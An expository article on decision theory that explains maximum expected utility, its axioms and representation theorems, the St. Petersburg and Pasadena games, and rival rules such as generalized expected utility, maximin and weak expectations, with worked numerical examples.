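# Decision rules that extend maximum expected utility: where they agree with it and where they depart

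## Maximum expected utility and the assumptions it rests on

Maximum expected utility (MEU) is the standard rule of choice in decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and values ought to guide its actions. It requires the agent to choose an option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, where utility is a number measuring how good an outcome is for that agent. Daniel Bernoulli worked with an early form of the rule in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms about preference in 1944, and Leonard Savage did the same in 1954 for cases in which the agent is not given the probabilities. Economists also use the rule to predict behaviour, and although these predictions are often wrong, their failure does not settle whether people ought to follow the rule.

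Many decision theorists who accept MEU for ordinary decisions think it needs extending. It gives no verdict on some gambles, and on others it gives one they find hard to believe. They have proposed rules that include MEU as a special case, or match it wherever it gives an answer, but differ from it elsewhere. Each proposal drops an assumption that MEU rests on.

### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is an option open to the agent. A state is a way the world might be, over which the agent has no control, and an outcome is what an act yields in a state. If f is an act and s a state, f(s) is the resulting outcome, u(f(s)) is its utility and p(s) is the probability of the state. The expected utility of the act is

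EU(f) = Σ p(s)·u(f(s)),

with the sum running over all the states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10 to her, staying dry while carrying one is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
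|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6·5 + 0.4·5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6·0 + 0.4·10 = 4 |

So she should take it, and would be right to do so at any chance of rain above one half.

The recommendation depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead. Their order is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the recommendation reverses. Carrying the umbrella used to lie halfway between the worst outcome and the best, and now it lies only a third of the way up. A theory that relies on this spacing needs an account of where it comes from, and the axioms provide one.

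### The axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. They imposed four conditions on these preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates in part with a choice of holidays.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered Amsterdam or Cardiff, she can name the one she would rather visit, or else she values them equally.
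- Transitivity: if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, then she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if one option lies between two others in her ranking, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the one in between. She might be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.
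- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.

Some of these axioms are easier to defend than others. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone with cyclic preferences could trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little cash for A. She would prefer each trade to keeping what she had, yet end up where she started with less money. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would accept no chance of death for the sake of $10, though most of them would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. It is not obvious that a rational person must be able to rank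 two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers require only that she could fill the gaps in her ranking without contradicting herself. Critics attack independence most.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts yield the same outcome should not affect how the agent ranks the acts. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, give an example with three horses. Someone who prefers $100 if horse A wins to $100 if horse B wins must also prefer $100 if A or C wins to $100 if B or C wins, because the two bets in each choice pay the same if C wins. Savage's own example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and so buys it. Pawitan and Lee object that this example involves only two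 acts, while the principle needs four, and that it actually illustrates dominance, the idea that an act which does better whatever happens is the better act. They are right, and the difference matters because one can accept dominance and still reject the sure-thing principle. When the agent knows the probabilities, the sure-thing principle is equivalent to independence.

The principle also requires states to be probabilistically independent of acts. Suppose a smoker treats "I live to eighty" as a state and reasons that it is worth the same to her whether or not she quits. She overlooks the fact that quitting makes it more likely. In Savage's system, she would have to redescribe her states, for example as facts about how her body responds to tobacco.

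### What a representation theorem delivers

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as following a certain rule. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies their four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected u.

To construct the utility function, the proof gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery over the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. For example, if Cardiff is best, Amsterdam is worst, and the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. Independence then lets her replace any outcome inside a lottery with its equivalent,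 so an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam becomes a 37.5 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 62.5 per cent chance of Amsterdam. Once every lottery is in this form, she only has to compare the chances of the best outcome, which are the lotteries' expected utilities. She therefore prefers a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to the even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If she had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and each new number would equal 4u + 1. Her preferences therefore fix her utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, just as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales measure the same temperatures. Changing either doesn't change the recommendation. Under 4u + 1, the first umbrella table gives 21 against 17 instead of 5 against 4. The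 theorem therefore also gives no meaning to adding one person's utilities to another's.

Savage's theorem also recovers the probabilities. If someone would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, Savage infers that she thinks the first event is more likely. Further postulates ensure that her choice of event doesn't depend on the size of the prize, and that the states can be divided as finely as one likes, for instance by the results of repeated coin tosses. From preferences alone, he then derives a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

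The mathematics is undisputed, but the conclusion that a rational agent maximizes expected utility requires two further assumptions. The first is that the axioms are requirements of rationality. The second is that an agent whose preferences fit the formula really has those probabilities and utilities. This second assumption is less secure than it looks because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, critics have shown that the same preferences also fit other formulas, in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent does not maximize expected utility. Pawitan and Lee accordingly read Savage's result as one about agents who behave as if they maximized expected utility, whether or not they are aware of any numbers. Even on this reading, anyone who departs from the rule where the theorem applies must say which axiom they give up.

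Another, older argument for maximizing expected utility appeals to the long run. Over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average gain per play is very likely to be close to the expected utility, so a policy of maximizing expected utility should do well. The argument gives only weak support for maximizing in choices that are not repeated, such as whom to marry, and even with many repetitions the result is not guaranteed.

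### What the rule takes for granted

Some of the assumptions behind MEU are axioms, and others are part of how the theory sets up a decision. Each proposal that extends the rule relaxes one of the following assumptions.

- The sum exists: adding up the terms p(s)·u(f(s)) gives a definite total, and the same total in whatever order one adds them.
- Values are finite: no outcome is so good or so bad that every chance of it, however small, outweighs all ordinary considerations.
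- All outcomes can be compared: the agent has a ranking even of careers to which she has never given a thought.
- There is one probability function: the agent's beliefs assign a single number to every event, including the draw of a ball from an urn whose mix of colours she does not know, as in Daniel Ellsberg's well-known example.
- Only the average matters: two gambles with the same expected utility are equally good however widely their results spread, which the choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953 seem to contradict.
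- Outcomes are fully described: "lemonade this weekend" will not do as an outcome if lemonade is worth more to the agent in hot weather than in cold.
- The choice affects only the branch in which it is made: what the agent does in one situation changes nothing in situations she is not in, an assumption that comes under strain in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted her choice and acted on the prediction.
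- Calculation is free: working out the sum costs the agent no time or effort.

### Two games without a finite expectation

The first two assumptions can fail even when every prize is finite, as two games show. In both games, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n.

The St. Petersburg game pays 2^n units of utility. Its expected utility is

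(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which passes any finite number if one goes on long enough. MEU therefore ranks the game above every finite prize, although the player has a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4 units.

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713 with prizes in money, and early replies focused on how much money is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728 that the value of money might grow only as the square root of the amount. With prizes of 2^n coins, the expected utility is then about 2.4, the same as that of a sure payment of just under six coins. But raising the prizes to 4^n coins makes the expected utility infinite again, because the square root of 4^n is 2^n. The modern version therefore states the prizes in utility.

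The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed anyone offering the St. Petersburg game as a liar, since "he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson have pointed out that an agent who gives the offer any chance of being honest, say one in a billion, still faces an infinite expected utility, because a billionth of infinity is infinity. For the same reason, MEU cannot rank a certainty of playing the game above that one-in-a-billion chance.

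The Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced, pays (−1)^(n−1)·2^n/n. The player wins 2 if the first heads comes on toss one, loses 2 if it comes on toss two, wins 8/3 on toss three, loses 4 on toss four, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …,

and these terms, added in this order, approach the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. That looks like a modest and sensible value for the game, until one adds the same terms in another order. Take one positive term and then two negative ones, over and over:

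1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is exactly half of the original series, so the total is now about 0.35.

Whether order matters depends on how a series converges. A series converges absolutely if its sum is still finite after every term is made positive, and then every ordering gives the same total. It converges conditionally if its sum is finite but becomes infinite when every term is made positive. The Pasadena series converges conditionally. Making its terms positive gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.

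Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that one can reorder a conditionally convergent series to reach any total. In the Pasadena series, the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. To reach 2, for example, one adds positive terms until the running total passes 2, which happens at 1/15, then subtracts 1/2, which brings it down to about 1.52. One then adds further positive terms until the total passes 2 again, at 1/41, subtracts 1/4, and continues in the same way. Neither the positive nor the negative terms run out, every term is eventually used, and the overshoots shrink towards zero because the terms do. Raising the target at each round sends the total to infinity instead.

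Summing the Pasadena game's terms in the order of the tosses does not settle its expected utility, because nothing in the formula for expected utility ranks one state ahead of another. Nover and Hájek illustrate this with a stack of cards that list the payoffs, one card for each possible outcome. If somebody drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, the game has not changed. The terms of the St. Petersburg series are all positive and add up to infinity in any order, whereas the Pasadena game has no expected utility, finite or infinite.

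The representation theorems do not help much with unbounded utility. *Great Expectations. Part I* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage in his main proof, worked with simple lotteries, which have finitely many possible outcomes. Savage's seventh postulate extends the theory to acts with infinitely many, and Pawitan and Lee state that utility must be bounded in this full version, with a ceiling on how good an outcome can be and a floor on how bad. Without a ceiling, somebody could construct a St. Petersburg game. Any chance of playing it, however small, would be better than any ordinary prize, which would violate continuity. Bounded utility rules out such games because their payoffs would have to exceed the bounds.

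Some economists, including Kenneth Arrow, took this as a reason to accept bounded utility. Nover and Hájek reject both that response and the proposal to restrict decision theory to finitely many states. They argue that a theory of rational choice should cover unbounded utilities because they are conceivable, even if everyone's actual utilities are bounded. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, report a proof by Terrence Fine that an agent with unbounded utilities can assign any finite values to the Pasadena and St. Petersburg games without violating the standard axioms. She can even value Pasadena above St. Petersburg, although St. Petersburg pays at least as much for every possible sequence of coin tosses.

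## What counts as an extension, and how one can be judged

People use the word "extension" for three different things, and the objections to one often miss the others.

A conservative extension keeps every verdict that MEU gives and adds verdicts only where MEU gives none. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with every payoff raised by one unit. Neither game has an expected utility, so MEU cannot rank them, yet Altadena's payoff is higher however the coin falls. A rule that ranks Altadena higher for this reason and otherwise matches MEU is a conservative extension. Relative expectation theory, which compares two options by adding up the differences between them, is meant to be one. Whether a rule counts as conservative can depend on how one interprets infinite expected utility. Raising every St. Petersburg payoff by one unit gives the Petrograd game, and both games have infinite expected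 utility. Preferring Petrograd contradicts MEU if one takes this to be a tie, but not if one takes it to be no verdict.

A parametric generalization has an adjustable element, and it becomes MEU at one setting. Suppose an agent scores each act by

V(f) = (1 − k)·EU(f) + k·min(f),

where min(f) is the utility of the act's worst outcome and k is a number from 0 to 1 that measures caution. At k = 0 this is MEU. Now set k at 1/2 and return to the walker with the umbrella, on a day when the chance of rain is 0.4:

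- Take the umbrella: EU = 5, V = ½·5 + ½·5 = 5.
- Leave it at home: EU = 6, V = ½·6 + ½·0 = 3.

MEU recommends leaving the umbrella and V recommends taking it, even though V includes MEU as a special case. MEU already gives an answer here, since the sum exists and all the outcomes are comparable. Anyone who sets k at 1/2 therefore thinks that MEU's answer is wrong, and needs to give a reason. The same need arises for risk-weighted expected utility, which lets an outcome's weight depend on how it ranks among the act's other outcomes. It also includes MEU as a special case and can disagree with it where MEU already gives an answer.

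The third approach, widened inputs, keeps MEU as the rule and changes its utilities or probabilities. One can allow infinite utilities, or describe outcomes in more detail, so that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed fortune differs from just winning nothing. The danger is that, with enough freedom over the inputs, any choice can be described as maximizing expected utility.

Some proposals are hard to classify. Maxmin expected utility scores an act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability functions, and it equals MEU when the set has one member. The rule covers cases that MEU does not if a rational agent may lack a single probability function, but it permits irrational choices if Savage was right that her preferences must reveal one.

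### Why containing the formula proves little

Having MEU as a special case is a very weak recommendation for a new rule, though advocates often cite it. Generalized expected utility, which Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern define in *Great Expectations. Part I*, fits every possible pattern of preference, including any that MEU produces.

They replace probability with a plausibility measure, which assigns each set of states a value that need not be a number. "Likely" and "very likely" would do. The empty set gets the lowest value, the set of all states gets the highest, and no set is more plausible than a larger set that includes it. Utilities need not be numbers either. An operation ⊗ stands in for multiplication and combines a plausibility with a utility, while ⊕ stands in for addition and must give the same result in any order. The score of an act is then

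GEU(a) = ⊕ Pl(a yields x) ⊗ x,

taken over all the utilities x that the act might yield. With ordinary numbers, probabilities, addition and multiplication, this is expected utility.

The theorem is that, for any preferences among acts, some choice of these ingredients makes the agent a maximizer of generalized expected utility. The proof uses a simple construction. Let each outcome be its own utility and each set of states its own plausibility. Let ⊗ pair states with an outcome, and let ⊕ pool the pairs. Leaving the umbrella at home then has the expected utility {(rain, wet), (no rain, dry)}, which is a complete description of the act. Each act is therefore its own expected utility, and these expected utilities can be ranked in whatever way the agent ranks the acts.

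Even someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fits this scheme. Chu and Halpern regard such generality as "a feature, not a bug", because they want a framework for studying decision rules, not a rule to follow. They also show which constraint on the ingredients corresponds to each of Savage's postulates. The guidance comes almost entirely from those constraints rather than from the form of the sum. The theorem covers only acts with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't help with the Pasadena game.

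A preference relation is one agent's ranking, whereas a decision rule turns any agent's utilities and beliefs into a ranking. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, ask which rules generalized expected utility can reproduce without altering the utilities and beliefs. It can reproduce a rule exactly when the rule meets two conditions. The rule must respect utility, which means ranking acts of constant utility by that utility. It must also be uniform: if two acts give every level of utility the same plausibility, it must treat them alike. (For rules that use no beliefs, only acts with the same utility in every state have to be treated alike.)

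Maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst outcome, meets both conditions. It results from giving every non-empty set of states a plausibility of 1, setting 1 ⊗ x equal to x, and defining x ⊕ y as the smaller of x and y. The "sum" for leaving the umbrella is then the smaller of 0 and 10. Maximin therefore counts as maximizing generalized expected utility, even though it ignores probability.

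Choquet expected utility, which replaces probabilities with weights that need not be additive, is not uniform. Suppose that across three states, act a pays 1, 2 and 3, and act b pays 3, 2 and 1. A set of states has weight 1 if it includes both of the first two states, and weight 0 otherwise. Every single state therefore has weight 0, so a uniform rule must rank a and b equally. The Choquet formula starts from the worst payoff and adds each further step up, multiplied by the weight of the states in which the act pays at least that much. Act a scores 1, because states two and three together have weight 0. Act b scores 2, because states one and two together have weight 1. Generalized expected utility can still reproduce this rule, and nearly every other, if the utilities and plausibilities may be replaced with others in the same order.

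### Agreement with MEU, and dominance

Almost any rule can contain MEU as a special case, so an extension has to be judged by its verdicts. It ought to agree with MEU where MEU is well founded, for instance where there are finitely many outcomes, known probabilities and comparable, finite values. Adding up differences passes this test, because with finitely many states the sum of the differences equals the difference between the sums. Maximin fails it badly, because under maximin one would reject a bet that wins a million units with 99.9999 per cent probability and otherwise loses one.

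The problem with this test is the phrase "well founded". The cautious rule V fails the test in the umbrella case, but its defender will reply that the average was never all that mattered, even there. The test mostly restates the disagreement when it is applied to a parametric generalization.

Dominance is less disputed. One act statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state of positive probability. A rule passes if it always ranks the dominating act higher. Maximin fails again, since it ranks an act that yields 0 in rain and 10 in sun no higher than one that yields 0 in rain and 5 in sun. MEU also fails, because it gives no ranking of the Altadena and Pasadena games.

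Stochastic dominance compares the chances of reaching each level of utility, instead of comparing outcomes state by state. On the toss of a fair coin, let f pay 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and let g pay 1 on heads and 11 on tails. Neither dominates the other statewise, because f does better on heads and g does better on tails. But g is at least as likely as f to reach any given level of utility, and more likely to reach some levels, so a rule that respects stochastic dominance must prefer g. Rules that adjust each probability separately can violate it. If a rule counts a probability of one half as 0.6 and leaves certainty at 1, an even chance of 10 or 9 scores 0.6·10 + 0.6·9 = 11.4, so the rule ranks this gamble above a certain 10, even though the gamble can never pay more than 10.

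A related test, stochastic equivalence, requires a rule to treat options as equally good when they offer the same chances of the same utilities. Ten units on heads should be as good as ten units on tails. This is harder to satisfy with infinite games. Suppose one St. Petersburg game runs until the first heads and another, on the same coin, runs until the first tails. Both offer the same chances of the same payoffs. If the first toss is heads, the heads game pays 2 and the tails game pays at least 4, with an infinite average. If the first toss is tails, the payoffs are swapped. Subtracting one game from the other state by state therefore gives an average difference of infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so this method can't rank the games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a repair by Christopher Meacham, who arranges each gamble's outcomes from worst to best before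 comparing them.

Stochastic equivalence is a slightly stronger assumption than it looks, since it implies that it never matters which state yields a payoff. Someone who wants to minimize regret will disagree, because her regret depends on what the other option would have paid in that same state.

### Plans and later choices

Many real decisions come in sequence, and an agent is dynamically consistent if she carries out the plan she judged best at the start. Allais's choices, in the version Ahmed and Salow use in *Don't Look Now*, show how this can fail. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

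| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| a₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer a₁ to a₂ and a₄ to a₃. This combination violates the sure-thing principle, because the two options in each pair have the same entry in the last column, and the pairs differ only in that column.

Suppose that someone with these preferences learns whether the number exceeds 11 before she chooses. If it does, her choice makes no difference. If it does not, she must choose between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of five million, whichever pair she started with. Unless it matters to her which pair that was, she will want the same thing in both cases, which cannot fit both of her original preferences. If she would now gamble, for example, she no longer prefers a₄ to a₃.

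Her response depends on how she approaches sequences of choices. A naive chooser adopts whichever plan looks best now and reconsiders at every step, so she sets out to take the million and ends up gambling. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later preferences, discards the plans she would not carry out, and picks the best remaining plan. She might pay to commit herself to a₄ before the news arrives. A resolute chooser takes the million because that was her plan, even though she would gamble if she faced the choice without an earlier plan.

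Peter Hammond turned this difficulty into an argument for MEU in 1988. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he restates it in terms of mistakes an agent could have foreseen. He borrows an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Hammond considers every finite decision tree, with branches for the agent's choices, chance and uncertain events, and requires a single set of preferences over consequences to explain her choices in all of them.

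In outline, the argument for independence starts with an agent who picks lottery L over lottery M when that is her entire problem. Now suppose a chance event comes first, so that she gets to choose between L and M with probability p and otherwise receives N. If she reaches the choice, what lies ahead is the same as in the original problem, so she picks L. The tree therefore yields L with probability p and N otherwise. Now suppose she must instead choose before the chance event, between "L with probability p, otherwise N" and "M with probability p, otherwise N". The same results are available as in the tree, so if only results matter, she must choose the mixture with L, as the independence axiom requires.

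Hammond proves that preferences pass his test if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. Continuity and some further conditions then yield MEU.

A resolute chooser rejects the step in which the agent picks L again, because she arrives at the choice with a plan and gives that plan weight. A sophisticated chooser rejects the step from equal results to equal choices, because what she ends up with depends on whether the tree lets her commit early. Neither is obviously irrational, and neither has been shown to contradict herself. The completeness result also establishes less than it seems to. Hammond infers preferences from the options that the agent would choose from each pair, and she always has to choose something. Someone who picks one of two careers that she cannot compare has not thereby ranked them.

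### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before she acts. Evidence is free if looking at it takes no money or time and loses her no opportunities. Good also assumed that looking does not influence the events she is betting on, that she will learn exactly which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true, and that she will then update by conditionalization, so that her new probability for h, after learning e, is her old probability for h given e.

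Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet that wins $1 if a horse named Red Rum wins and loses $1 if he doesn't. Suppose the bettor thinks he has an even chance, so betting and not betting are both worth 0. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the bettor would put Red Rum's chance at 0.7 after a favourable tip and 0.3 after an unfavourable one. If the bettor listens to the tipster and bets only after a favourable tip, her expected gain is 0.5·(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 dollars, or 20 cents.

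The general proof compares two sums. Someone who looks can choose the best act for each piece of evidence e, while someone who does not look must use one act throughout:

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ p(h and e)·u(a(h)) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ p(h and e)·u(a(h)).

Choosing the maximum separately for each e can only help, because one could always choose the same act every time.

This suggests a test: a rule should never lead an agent to pay to avoid free information. The sophisticated Allais chooser fails this test because she will pay $1 not to hear whether the number exceeds 11. She wants a₄ and knows that the news might tempt her to gamble. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose, and that this result too depends heavily on the approach to sequential choice.

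Paying for ignorance looks absurd, and critics have used this against theories that permit Allais's preferences. Ahmed and Salow set out several replies. One is that nobody actually sells ignorance to such people. Another is that the chooser didn't waste her dollar, because she would have abandoned a₄ on hearing the news, so getting it for free was never really open to her. A third is that a resolute chooser avoids the problem by listening to the news and taking a₄ anyway.

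The most important reply is that the test begs the question. A little evidence can mislead by making a true proposition look less likely than before. Under MEU, the expected benefit of free evidence always makes up for this risk, but under a theory that permits more aversion to risk, it may not. Someone who already doubts independence therefore has no neutral reason to accept the test. The same applies to Hammond's argument, whose two contested steps together amount to independence. Both arguments still have some value because they show what giving up the axiom would involve, which some people will find unacceptable.

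Even someone who maximizes expected utility can have reason not to look at evidence if it is inexact. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance tells the agent the hand's position to within one, so if it is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can bet on "odd" or "even", and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, she values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. But if the hand is at 53, two of the three positions left open are even, so after looking she buys the bet on "even" and loses. Wherever the hand points, looking leads her to buy the losing bet. If she could tell exactly what her evidence was, she could work out that the hand was at 53. The example therefore assumes that she cannot, which some philosophers reject.

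Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle, conditionality, which says that an agent should make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. For example, if she is betting on a coin toss, she could program a computer to bet on heads if the coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, without ever learning which it is. She can still choose heads either way or tails either way, so her best option is at least as good as before, whatever quantity she maximizes. This principle does not presuppose independence. The Allais chooser satisfies it, but so does nearly everyone else, so it is a poor test for telling good rules from bad ones.

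### What a representation theorem can justify

One could instead ask whether the axioms are plausible in themselves. Dropping continuity seems reasonable to someone who thinks that eternal life has infinite value, but dropping transitivity just to save a formula seems unreasonable. Independence looks compelling when choosing between holidays, but it has surprising consequences. Ahmed and Salow cite Matthew Rabin's result that if someone maximizes expected utility, values each extra dollar less than the last, and always declines an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, she must also decline an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

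Some extensions have representation theorems of their own, but Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that such theorems don't show even MEU to be rational. An agent's behaviour can fit the formula without the agent following it, just as a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. A man who wants the glass of whisky in front of him more than anything else could pour it down the sink and still satisfy the axioms, provided that his behaviour fits that of some puritan who maximizes expected utility.

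The argument therefore depends on the premise that the agent really has the probabilities and utilities in the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg think this premise fails on any reading. It lacks support as a claim about psychology, and if it is a definition of belief and desire, it makes the norm trivial, since everyone the definition applies to already maximizes expected utility.

Two philosophers have tried to do without the premise, at least when arguing that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. David Christensen proposed that anyone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize if B is true to the same prize if A is true. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this norm does not single out probabilities. Replacing each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns 0 into −1, one half into 0 and certainty into infinity. The new numbers violate the laws of probability but keep every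 proposition in the same order, so they satisfy Christensen's norm equally well. Lyle Zynda answered that such numbers are just another notation for the same beliefs. In that case, though, it would make no sense to say that someone thinks A is much more likely than B.

The fallback claim that people ought to choose as if they maximized expected utility adds nothing to the claim that their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, which was where the argument began. Meacham and Weisberg seem to be right about this, and their point applies equally to theorems for rival rules. A critic can use such a theorem to see which axioms to attack, but the theorem cannot make them any more plausible. Generalized expected utility is an extreme case, because its representation theorem needs no axioms at all.

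### Parameters and computation

A rule's verdicts should not depend on arbitrary choices, such as the unit of utility. A rule that subtracts a tenth of the variance from the expected utility fails this test. An even chance of 0 or 4 has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores 1.6 and beats a certain 1. Multiplying every utility by ten only changes the unit, but the gamble then has an average of 20 and a variance of 400, so it scores −20 and loses to a certain 10.

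The cautious rule V avoids this problem, because the average and the minimum grow together, but it still needs a value for k. If k is a matter of taste, the theory permits everything from MEU to maximin. If rationality requires a particular value, someone has to explain why it is, say, 0.5 rather than 0.4. Rules that ignore very small probabilities have the same difficulty with their cut-off. For example, a one in 1.5 million chance of winning 10 million units is worth nothing if the cut-off is one in a million, but more than six units if it is one in two million.

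An agent must also be able to work out what a rule recommends. Chu and Halpern's all-purpose construction can't help her do this, because she would need to know her ranking of the acts before she could calculate their scores. MEU is often impractical too. Richard Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, points out that nobody could list every relevant feature of the world, and that dividing up the possibilities by weather has little point if the agent can't judge the chance of rain. A usable description of a decision has to balance the quality of the choice against the effort of making it.

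Hammond accepts that even a rational agent must use a limited decision tree, and he does not count consequences outside it as predictable. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) deals with trees that end early, where the agent puts a subjective value on whatever might follow. A chess player similarly looks a few moves ahead and then judges the position. She may later regret her move without having made a foreseeable mistake.

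## Giving a value to gambles that have no expectation: weak expectations and ignored small probabilities

The Pasadena game is hard to value because of its tail, the huge gains and losses that have tiny probabilities. One way to value it is to cut off gains and losses above a certain size and then let that size grow without limit. If done carefully, this preserves all of MEU's verdicts. Another way is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. This gives a value to more games, but it overturns MEU's verdicts even on gambles with only two outcomes.

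### Weak expectations

The standard axioms let an agent assign any finite value to the Pasadena game. Hájek and Nover suggested in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that further axioms might narrow the range. Kenny Easwaran proposed one such constraint in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), that the value of playing once should depend on what playing many times would bring.

The proposal builds on two theorems about long runs. Suppose someone plays a gamble n times, independently, and let Aₙ be her average payoff per play. Both theorems apply if the gamble has a finite expected utility E.

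- The weak law of large numbers: for any margin, however small, the probability that Aₙ is within that margin of E approaches 1 as n grows.
- The strong law of large numbers: with probability 1, the averages A₁, A₂, A₃, … converge to E.

The weak law applies to one number of plays at a time, rather than to the whole infinite run as the strong law does. The average could therefore satisfy the weak law and still keep straying from E forever, as long as it strayed more and more rarely.

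Easwaran turned the weak law into a definition. A gamble's weak expectation is the number v, if there is one, for which the probability that Aₙ lies within any given margin of v approaches 1. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, give the exact condition for a finite v. Let X be the payoff, and let X_c be the same gamble with every gain or loss larger than c replaced by 0. Then v is the weak expectation if and only if

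1. x·Pr(|X| > x) approaches 0 as x grows, and
2. E(X_c) approaches v as c grows.

The first condition requires thin tails, meaning that large payoffs must become improbable faster than they become large. Pasadena meets it because, for n ≥ 2, winning or losing more than 2^n/n takes more than n tosses, which has a probability of 1/2^n. The product of the amount and the probability is therefore 1/n, which approaches 0. Pasadena also meets the second condition, because a cut-off just above the size of the n-th payoff leaves an expectation of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … ± 1/n, which approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Dropping Nover and Hájek's cards doesn't change this value, because the payoffs are added in order of size, whatever order the cards are in. Altadena's weak expectation is one unit higher, about 1.69, so the rule ranks it above Pasadena.

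Weak expectation is a conservative extension of MEU. If a gamble has a finite expected utility, its weak expectation is equal to it. The gamble's series converges absolutely, so adding the terms in order of size gives the usual total, and the tails are as thin as a weak expectation requires. Vallentyne and Lauwers extend the definition to infinite values, so the St. Petersburg game still has infinite value.

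The average payoff in the Pasadena game settles down very slowly. A single play shifts the average of n plays by more than one unit only if it wins or loses more than n. The chance of at least one such play is about 6 per cent in a million plays and about 3 per cent in a billion. This chance tends to zero as the number of plays grows, so a player who commits herself in advance to enough plays can be almost sure of averaging close to 0.69. But the chance that the n-th play exceeds n is roughly 1/(n·log₂ n), and these chances add up to infinity, so such plays keep occurring forever. Easwaran proved that, with probability 1, the average eventually goes above any given value and below any given value. A player who may quit whenever she wants can therefore be almost certain of making any profit she chooses, whatever constant price she pays per play.

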